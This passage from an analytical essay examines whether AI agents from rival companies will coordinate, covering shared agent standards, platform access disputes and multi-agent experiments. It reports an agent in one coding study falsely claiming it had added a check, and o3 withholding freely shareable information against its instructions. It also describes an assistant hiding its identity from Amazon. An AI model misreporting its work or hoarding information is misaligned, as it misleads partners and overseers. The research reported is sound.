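Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B testing. Testing gives A an expected score of 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, and skipping gives it *p*, so A does better by testing if *p* is above 0.4. If each firm thinks the other is more than 40% likely to test, both will test, and neither then gains by stopping.

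Now suppose that releasing early while the rival is still testing wins many customers, and so scores 5 instead of 1. Testing beats skipping only if 6*p* − 2 is greater than 5*p*, which is impossible because the probability *p* would have to exceed 2. Both firms therefore skip testing and score 0, although each would score 4 if both tested. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation: trust, which raises *p*, and a favourable change in any of the four scores. For instance, a warranty claim against a firm that skipped testing lowers its score for releasing early while the rival tests.

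The game probably overstates the difficulty in some respects. Askell and colleagues note that companies meet repeatedly, so a firm that skips this year may find that nobody tests with it next year. They also say their argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and that companies that enter a market later often do better by learning from the pioneers' mistakes. If that holds for agents, the temptation to skip is closer to 1 than to 5.

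Industries have sometimes organised such work themselves. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged public trust in all American nuclear companies, they founded and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and, as OpenAI recounts, shares the results within the industry. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's equivalent, and suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose penalties.

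## What have AI companies done about compatibility so far?

The theory suggests that rivals of similar size will usually connect their products and that a company with a large lead often won't. AI companies' conduct since late 2024 mostly fits. Developers quickly adopted shared technical standards for agents without a regulator ordering them to. But Amazon, Meta and Google each restricted rivals' AI on a service that already had a vast number of users, and all three cases went before a court or a competition authority.

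### Two standards that rivals adopted

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a sales database. If 10 AI applications each need to work with 100 tools, developers would have to write 1,000 connectors to cover every pair. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. Anthropic gains when a rival adopts MCP, because more toolmakers then have a reason to support it, and Claude can use their tools too.

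Rivals adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol within about a year of its release. According to the project's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the standard by December 2025. The project also counted 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools to AI applications, and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* specifies that the download figure covers the Python and TypeScript kits. The figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

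Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents, in April 2025. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as a "common language" for agents built with different software. In June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. More than 100 companies supported it by then, and Google said the newest were Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the network company Cisco. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, and that Google, Microsoft and AWS had built it into their platforms.

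Companies probably use A2A much less than MCP, but the published figures don't measure the same thing. MCP's figures count downloads and servers, while A2A's count supporters, which may not use the standard at all. The best evidence of a gap is that few products in the 2025 index supported A2A when the best-known AI applications already supported MCP. A gap would also make sense because MCP can help a single agent immediately, for example by connecting it to a calendar, whereas A2A is useful only when there is another agent to communicate with.

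Both inventors gave up control of their standards. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project as well. A2A followed in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A company that owns a standard can change it to favour its own products, so rivals take a risk by depending on it. A neutral owner removes most of that risk. These donations are good evidence for premise 1, at least for the part about interfaces.

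### What the standards settle and what they leave open

An MCP server sends the AI application a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the information it needs. A calendar tool might need a title, a date and a time. The model reads the list and chooses a tool, the application sends the request in the agreed format, and the server returns the result. Anthropic's November 2025 additions include server identity and support for jobs that finish later. Only one agent makes decisions in this exchange, since the calendar carries out the request. If two agents use the same calendar, MCP gives both access but has no rule for which should give way when they want the same hour.

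A2A covers communication between two agents that both make decisions. Each agent publishes a description that lists its skills and address. Another agent reads the description and sends a request. The receiving agent can open a task, report a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed", and return the result. Neither agent has to reveal its reasoning or tools to the other.

Suppose a shopper's agent and a florist's agent both use A2A to arrange one delivery with a courier's agent. The shopper's agent asks for Thursday and the florist's asks for Wednesday, though either day would suit both as long as they agree. The courier's agent has two valid requests, and A2A doesn't determine which one to follow. When the courier's agent tells the other two about the clash, both switch at the same time, so the shopper's agent asks for Wednesday, the florist's asks for Thursday, and the requests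 still conflict.

If they do settle on Thursday, the courier's agent marks the task "completed", meaning that it has finished the task. That doesn't establish whether the courier has promised to come on Thursday or only plans to, or whether it will pay if the flowers arrive late. The three companies might cover this in a contract, but the shopper's agent may never have dealt with this courier before.

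A general standard can sensibly leave such questions out, because a delivery promise and a hotel booking need different rules. Industries can add their own, as many did long ago for electronic purchase orders. Agents that use language models can also ask each other what "confirmed" means, which earlier software couldn't do. The number of downloads or supporters a standard has doesn't show whether agents will think to ask.

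### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI search start-up, released Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not permit this, and it sued in November 2025.

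Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites to identify the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant.

Amazon's stated reason is security. It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon also launched its own agents in 2025.

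In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the shopper is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the anti-hacking law, using Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

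Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on 1 December a judge narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The judges who ruled in August limited their decision to the facts before them, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* points out that platforms may now turn to their terms of service and to technical barriers.

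On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and told shoppers that using an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) lists Amazon's three reasons: Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use its shop, Muse doesn't identify itself, and Muse appears to store customers' login details. Amazon says such agents should operate openly and respect a site's decision on whether to take part.

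The complaint about login details is reasonable, since a thief with a stolen password could shop with the customer's money. But Amazon also objects to some shopping agents that identify themselves. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks named programs to stay away. On 22 September, Amazon's file asked 99 programs to stay off the entire site, including GoogleAgent-Shopping.

Developers of other agents have probably noticed. If an agent that gives its name gets blocked and one that looks like an ordinary shopper gets through, developers will prefer not to identify their agents. Amazon is then less likely to learn which agent caused a botched order, and the agent's developer can't ask Amazon for help.

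### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Businesses can connect their software to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, to talk to customers. Until January 2026, AI companies could use this connection too. In her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, named ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke as assistants that people could reach on WhatsApp.

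On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to ban companies whose main product on the platform was an AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to new companies and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. Shops could still use AI to answer questions about their products, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained on WhatsApp. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* adds that Meta had previously encouraged AI companies to build such chatbots and had given some of them technical support. Meta built its own assistant into WhatsApp in Turkey the same month it announced the ban.

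Meta said that WhatsApp wasn't meant for AI chatbots and that they put a heavy load on its servers, according to ID.nl's *Europa bepaalt*. It also argued that WhatsApp isn't a key channel for chatbots because people can get them from app stores, websites and elsewhere, AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reports.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals to WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The order lasts until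 the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission had used its power to issue interim orders only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

Meta announced an appeal. Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) quotes its complaint that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, while many European businesses pay for it. That is a fair objection to a price of zero, but it doesn't justify the earlier ban, which kept rivals out at any price. The full decision, published in October, also rejects Meta's arguments about technical pressure, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had returned to WhatsApp by July. The Turkish authority has issued a similar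 order, and Italy has its own investigation.

The Commission's reasoning resembles the economic theory. According to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, the Commission considers Meta dominant because WhatsApp has a large user base and strong network effects, which make it hard for people to switch. The article also notes that EU law makes it easier to find an abuse when a dominant company withdraws access than when it never gave any. A cautious company might therefore decide that it is safer never to open its service to other companies' agents.

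### Android and the European Union

About 60% of mobile users in the EU use Android, Google's phone operating system. The Commission found that Google largely reserves some of Android's functions for its own AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU demands deeper Android access for rival AI under tough new rules* (2026). For example, only Google's assistant could fully use a spoken phrase such as "Hey Google" to wake up, or carry out tasks inside other apps.

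On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 such functions to rivals. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof of abuse first. Google must make the changes in the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 (The Hacker News, *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen*, 2026). A second decision requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web, in January 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google*, 2026).

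Google strongly opposed the Android decision, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety protections and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The Commission partly accommodated this concern by letting Google require certification for five of the 11 functions, including the one that lets an assistant operate other apps by imitating taps and typing. Google chooses the independent certifiers but can't overrule their decision on a particular assistant. The other six functions, which include continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, need the user's consent but no certificate. Google may ask the Commission to require certification for one of them if it can show good cause.

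Security is a harder question here than in the WhatsApp case, since an assistant with access to a phone's camera and messages could do a lot of damage. But the Commission also noted that Google's own AI services can use the phone's sensors with fewer consent requests than rivals' apps. If the access itself is dangerous, one would expect Google to apply similar checks to its own assistant. Google might answer, correctly, that it knows its own software better than other companies' software.

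The order also creates new opportunities for coordination failures between agents. A certified assistant will be able to draft emails and change calendar events. Suppose a user with two such assistants asks one to move Friday's lunch to Monday, while the other detects that her train is cancelled and emails her guest to propose Saturday. Both are acting to help her with the access the Commission wanted them to have, but someone still has to make sure that each takes the other into account.

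### Who opened and who closed

Google, Amazon and Meta have each opened up in markets where they needed other companies to join in, and restricted access where customers already had to come to them. Their position in each market mattered more than their size. Google gave away A2A but reserved some Android functions for its own assistant. Amazon's cloud business supports A2A, while its online store blocks other companies' agents. Meta banned rivals' assistants from WhatsApp, then launched a shopping agent that Amazon blocked. Meta is also helping to draft a standard for how customers' agents deal with companies' agents.

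This broadly matches the theory about large and small networks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so closely matched in AI models that none could expect to establish its own standard alone. Perplexity, like Honeywell with its IBM adapter, connected to a larger firm's product without permission. Meta's fee shows that payment doesn't always solve the problem, because a dominant company can set a price that nobody will pay.

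Amazon and Meta don't fit the simple model exactly. A large firm in the model would lose the extra price it charges, but if Perplexity is right, Amazon would lose advertising income. Meta seems to have wanted WhatsApp's users for Meta AI, which competes in a different market from messaging. These motives lead to the same refusal, but a fee might satisfy a shop that only fears losing advertising income, and would do less for a company that wants the assistant market for itself.

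There are also only three cases, and they are well known because they led to lawsuits or investigations. Companies that agree to connect their agents attract less attention, and so do small developers who can't afford a lawyer when a platform turns them away. The cases show that refusals happen at some of the largest platforms, but not how common they are.

Whether companies opened their systems voluntarily matters to the sceptical case. Developers adopted MCP and A2A voluntarily, as premise 1 predicts. WhatsApp reopened because the Commission ordered it, and Android will open further for the same reason. Perplexity's Assistant has a court ruling in its favour over its use on Amazon, but Amazon does not help it. The Assistant works from screenshots of pages that Amazon designed for people and can redesign at any time, and Amazon has no commercial reason to check that the Assistant can still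 use them.

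## How well do agents from different developers coordinate today?

Standards such as MCP and A2A let agents from different companies exchange messages, but the agents still have to work out what to do with those messages. Premise 2 is that agents will get better at this as models improve. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this premise with puzzles, shared programming jobs and simple games in which the agents have the same goal.

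The experiments make up to three comparisons. Comparing one agent working alone with two working together measures how much performance is lost when agents have to coordinate. Comparing two copies of one model with two different models shows whether an unfamiliar partner makes things worse. Comparing older models with newer ones shows whether the problem is shrinking, as it should be if premise 2 is true. Most of the evidence comes from the first comparison, and very little comes from the third.

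### Two halves of one maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes that most of them could at least partly solve alone. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other however they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. Each pair was scored on how much of the route it completed, so a pair that stopped two steps from the goal when the shortest route was eight steps scored 0.75.

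Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. To check whether splitting the map in two caused this, the researchers also gave both pieces to a single agent. Only about a third of the models did significantly worse with the split map, so the main difficulty was working with a partner.

In one run, two copies of xAI's Grok 3 used coordinates to describe the squares. Although they were the same model, one wrote the row first and the other read the column first. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in either order. As with the narrow road, either order works if both agents use it.

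A good opening message can prevent this. When OpenAI's o3 opened a conversation, it set out its coordinate system, stated the starting square and asked for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, explained only what the map symbols meant. Both could solve mazes alone, but pairs of o3 did far better than pairs of GPT-4.1 mini.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers. When they had to work with a copy of themselves, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success, and the strongest also lost some, but less. Failed pairs tended to make the same mistakes: an agent invented a fact that neither had seen, didn't ask its partner for a missing one, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted its partner's answer without checking it.

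Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each of these four mistakes, which recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 percentage points) without any retraining. The result supports the sceptical case, because a developer can easily add four instructions. However, both agents in each pair received the same instructions, and a company can rewrite only its own agent's. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss can be recovered when only one agent has the instructions.

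### A partner from another developer

Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, with three much stronger models. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Stronger model | Two copies of the stronger model | Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71–0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.72–0.73 |

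Each mixed pair scored closer to the stronger model than to the weaker one. The weak agent's owner sees its results double, but the strong agent's owner gets worse results than it would with an equally strong partner. A company that saves money by running its agent on a cheap model therefore shifts part of the resulting loss onto the companies it deals with, which is an externality.

The pair of OpenAI models did no better than the pairs from different developers, but the experiment included only one same-developer pair, which is too few to detect a modest advantage.

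Davidson and colleagues tested more combinations of models and got more varied results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse together than either did with a copy of itself, which suggests that their habits were incompatible. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did slightly better together than with copies of themselves, but the difference was within the margin of error. Overall, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when a model worked with its own copy. Disagreement sometimes helped, though, and Grok 3 mini kept its score high with several partners partly because it challenged wrong moves instead of giving in.

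Which agent speaks first can also affect the results. When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, in which case o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 improved the results of two weaker agents that then continued without it. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation between weak agents worked less well. This pattern may not be general, because in Sun and colleagues' experiment the GPT-5 pair scored slightly higher when the weaker model went first.

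Different models can usually work together on a puzzle, and how well they do seems to depend more on how strong they are than on who made them. But in these experiments one team of researchers gave both agents the same rules and task, whereas two companies would each write their own instructions, connect their own tools and decide what their agent may reveal. These differences could matter more than the choice of model, as they did in the simulation where two copies of GPT-3.5 learned different countries' driving rules and blocked an emergency vehicle.

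### Programmers who talk and still fail

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on more realistic work, using 652 tasks from 12 widely used open-source projects. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each must add a different feature. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping parts of the code. Each agent works on its own copy and can't see the other's changes, but they can message each other at any time. A program then merges their work and runs the tests for both features.

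Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that added both features itself succeeded about twice as often. The researchers chose features that were likely to clash, so these results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary programming. Each pair consisted of two copies of one model, so the experiment measures how much working together reduces success, but not the effect of an unfamiliar partner.

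Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but when Khatua and colleagues switched off messaging, the success rate didn't change significantly. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had clashing edits in 29% of cases, against 52% for pairs that didn't. But the merged code could still be wrong. In one case, two agents agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so their edits fit together but the code's behaviour was incompatible.

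The researchers examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

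Better habits could prevent some of this. An agent can paste the code it has written instead of only announcing it, so its partner can check the work. Khatua and colleagues saw successful pairs agree on exact boundaries and confirm them, but this was rare. Rewording the agents' instructions helped only marginally in their study, but it helped more in Sun and colleagues' puzzles. Perhaps this is because each puzzle has only a few facts that the agents need to exchange, while a piece of software has too many to list.

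On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. The sample is small and the tasks were evidently easier than average, but the decline matters for markets in which many companies' agents interact.

Combining models can also work well. *MoCo* (2026) reports that combinations of models solved some problems in general knowledge, safety and coding that none of the models had solved alone. Most of its methods use extra training to decide how the models should work together. Companies planning a long partnership could do similar training, but an agent that meets a stranger's agent on a website can't.

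### A list of ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify these failures, but it is already somewhat dated because it used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era. It studied seven popular systems that split a job among several agents. Human experts read records of the agents' work and sorted the failures into 14 types, and they agreed closely when they classified the same records. According to a later version of the paper, the collection grew to more than 1,600 records, and an automated judge matched the experts well enough to label them.

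The 14 types of failure fall into three groups. Some come from system design, as when an agent ignores its task or repeats steps it has already done. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's contribution or guesses instead of asking for clarification. The rest are failures to check the result. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better design would prevent some failures, but the ones they identified need more sophisticated solutions.

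Someone designed each of these systems as a whole, so the list describes teams inside one organisation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the list to agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the older failures disappear. For example, agents that have always kept separate conversation histories can't lose a shared one. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, get worse. Some new failures occur only with separate owners or private information, such as an agent never discovering that another could have helped it. Under A2A, a badly written agent description could cause that failure even if no message goes wrong.

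The 2025 list also doesn't cover everything that goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected faults that developers had reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In a random sample of 50, 39 didn't fit any of the list's 14 types. Still, the 2025 list distinguishes more finely between coordination failures, which are the ones that matter here. A developer who fixed all 14 types would remove many of the reasons its own agents fail when working together, but would still know little about how they behave with another company's agents.

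### Do better models coordinate better?

Premise 2 could be true even if the gap between agents' success rates alone and together grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model completes 50% of tasks alone and 25% in a pair, and a newer one completes 90% alone and 60% in a pair. The gap has widened from 25 points to 30, but pairs now fail 40% of the time instead of 75%. Customers care about the failures, so this would be progress. A small gap also does not necessarily mean good coordination. The weakest models in *CooperBench* had small gaps because they solved so few tasks alone that their scores could not fall much in pairs.

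Both puzzle experiments mostly support the premise that more capable models coordinate better. Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lost a smaller share of their solo success when working together. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, generally did better in pairs, though Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against it. The experiment was designed to make cooperation as easy as possible. Ten agents played for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public list showed who held what. Agents lost nothing by asking for information or by sending it, since senders kept their own copies.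 The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything others asked for completed 204 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across the eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance, with a correlation of 0.16.

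To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request on o3's behalf, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it understood how to play. When a program made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%. In its private notes, o3 called information "a great bargaining chip", although the game involved no bargaining and agents gained nothing by withholding information. But each agent's score depended only on the tasks it completed itself, which may have made the game look like a contest.

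The instructions gave the agents a common interest, but o3 often acted as if its goals clashed with those of the other agents. If more capable models are more inclined to look for an advantage, some failures that begin as miscoordination could turn into something closer to conflict.

With only eight models, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship. The researchers measured ability by people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, which may have little to do with how well a model works in a team. Automation also seems to have changed some of the behaviour it was meant to isolate. o3-mini scored 50% when it did everything itself but only 17% when a program made its requests, which is hard to explain if the agents were just refusing to help.

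The failures were also fairly easy to reduce. A bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the optimum. Telling GPT-5 mini to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit immediately doubled its output. A developer that saw these results could make such changes quickly. But if the agents belonged to different companies, someone would have to pay the bonus, and each developer would have to trust the others to give their agents the same instructions.

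The results suggest that ability improves coordination most when the hard part is understanding a partner, and less reliably when an agent has to decide whether to help. For example, o3 did very well in the mazes, where neither agent could finish without the other, but was second worst at sharing information for free.

None of these studies ran the same test on successive generations of a developer's main models. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in that order. But GPT-5 is a flagship model and the other two are small, so any improvement could come from its size rather than its being newer. The paper on o3 and o3-mini compares two models from the same year. The strongest models in *CooperBench* date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them, so its 25% figure is probably out of date.

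To test premise 2 more fairly, researchers could run *CooperBench* on every new flagship model, once with two copies of it and once with the new model paired with an older model from a rival developer. If the success rate rose steadily in both pairings, premise 2 would be well supported. A rise only with the copies would suggest that developers were improving teamwork within their own products, which companies have good reason to do anyway, and that agents paired with other developers' agents were benefiting much less.

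### When conditions change

In the mazes, the code and the information game, the agents had a clear task and a partner that was also trying to complete it. None of these tests included a shortage, a broken connection or a sudden rush of orders. The results are therefore evidence about everyday failures, which are also the ones customers are most likely to notice and report.

A few researchers have begun to simulate harder conditions. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) studies coordination failures in simplified financial settings, though its results aren't meant as forecasts of real crises. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated town modelled on a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and spoke to one another, and some ran businesses and could set prices and wages.

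When 12 times as many tourists arrived, the businesses took in 4.6 times as much money. Wages barely moved, and owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices in town. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. In a real town, busy cafés would probably raise prices or pay more to attract staff.

This is weak evidence about coordination. The agents had no common goal, so the frozen prices aren't miscoordination in the strict sense, and the researchers acknowledge that their menu setup made prices slow to change. The figures for the twelvefold increase compare towns that were quiet throughout with towns that were busy throughout, so they don't show how agents respond to a sudden surge. The researchers work for the company that built the simulation, and each condition had only nine runs.

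Replacing the simulation's underlying model, Alibaba's Qwen, with a small OpenAI model changed every outcome the researchers measured, whereas removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any of them. A company that tested its agent in a simulated town full of Qwen agents could therefore learn little about how it would do among agents running on other models. With both models, 94–97% of attempts to start a conversation with another agent failed, but the agents kept trying and didn't noticeably shift to tools that worked. Every run used a single model for all 100 agents, so the simulation doesn't show how agents from several developers would respond to the same change in demand.

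## How did drivers come to follow shared rules, and is it a fair comparison?

Researchers have tested AI agents on shared tasks for only a few years, while people have been meeting on roads for centuries. The sceptical case is that agents should learn to work together because drivers learned to share the road. The history partly supports this. In most places, custom settled which side of the road people kept to, without any central planner. Governments then made the rule uniform across countries, replaced rules that worked badly, and forced many of the changes that made driving safer.

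### Custom chose a side and law made it uniform

People kept to one side of the road long before there were cars. Lawmakers began to write the habit into law in the late 18th century. Pennsylvania told traffic on a new toll road to keep right in 1792, Denmark adopted the same rule in 1793, and Britain required drivers to keep left in 1835. Laws like these probably confirmed what most local people already did, since few places had the police to enforce anything else.

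Custom alone left different places with different rules. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) quotes a 1903 travel guide to Italy, according to which vehicles kept left around Rome and right in most other districts. In Canada, Quebec and Ontario originally drove on the right and the other provinces on the left. The prairie provinces chose the right when settlers arrived, but British Columbia did not. Canada began moving everyone to the right in the 1920s, and Newfoundland switched only in 1947, shortly before it joined the country.

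A driver in Rome had to follow the same rules as other drivers there, but lost nothing by differing from people he would never meet. As people made longer journeys, the differences became a problem, but by then each district had a reason to want the others to change. Peyton Young (1996) gives a similar example from the railways in *The Economics of Convention*. New South Wales and Victoria built tracks of different widths, and until the late 20th century trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way.

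### How a rule can emerge with nobody in charge

In 1993 Young had published a mathematical model of how a group could arrive at a shared rule without a leader or a meeting. The people in it know little and don't plan ahead. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, explains how it works:

1. In each round, chance selects the people who meet, such as two drivers approaching each other.
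2. Each of them learns what happened in *k* of the last *m* encounters, picked at random.
3. Each assumes that the other will behave as people did in that sample, and chooses the action that scores best against it.
4. The new encounter joins the record and the oldest one drops out.

Suppose *m* is 10 and *k* is 3, and that a safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0. A driver then does best to copy whichever side most of the three sampled drivers chose. The chance that the next driver keeps left depends on the record as follows:

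| Of the last 10 drivers, how many kept left | Chance that the next driver keeps left |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 82% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 9 or 10 | 100% |

A small lead tends to grow, because each driver follows the majority in a sample rather than matching its proportions. Once nine of the last ten drivers have kept left, any sample of three contains at least two of them, so everyone keeps left from then on. If the record starts with five drivers on each side, either rule can win by chance. Two neighbouring towns can therefore end up with opposite rules even if their people are alike.

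The group may take a while to settle, but it will settle eventually. If it has at least a 1% chance of settling in any given stretch of rounds, the chance that it is still unsettled after 500 such stretches is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The result depends on drivers seeing only part of the record of past encounters. Bokrantz describes two drivers who must decide who yields. The one who goes first scores about 1.4 (exactly √2, which rules out ties), the one who yields scores 1, and both score 0 if they do the same thing. If both drivers see the complete record, and it contains only encounters where both went or both yielded, they have the same information and reason the same way. They therefore make the same choice and fail, as does every pair after them. If each driver sees a different part of the record, they will sometimes choose differently, which ends the run of failures.

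Young also lets people make occasional mistakes, so a settled rule can change. The group doesn't always settle on the best rule. In Bokrantz's example, two hunters can catch a stag together and score 4 each, or hunt hares. A hare hunter scores 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter scores nothing. Hunting the stag pays off only if the other hunter is more than two thirds likely to do the same. If each hunter samples ten past hunts, four mistakes are enough to make a stag hunter switch to hares, but it takes seven to make a hare hunter switch back. When mistakes are rare, the group spends nearly all its time hunting hares, although everyone would prefer to hunt stags.

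Choosing a side of the road is easier, because neither side is the cautious option. *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) uses a related model to show that groups in a pure matching game like this one will very probably end up with the rule that benefits them most. But the proof applies to the long run, and the model gives no estimate of how long that is. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) gives an example of how slowly a custom can change. After the early 1960s, Americans could retire at any age from 62 to 65 for about the same expected benefits, but an unusual number still retired at exactly 65 until well into the 1990s.

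Experiments support some of this. Young describes one by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli, in which pairs of strangers earned a reward if they independently gave the same name to a picture of a face. When anyone could be paired with anyone, the whole group was using one name by round 24 of 25. When people were paired only with their four nearest neighbours in a ring, the group split into several areas that used different names.

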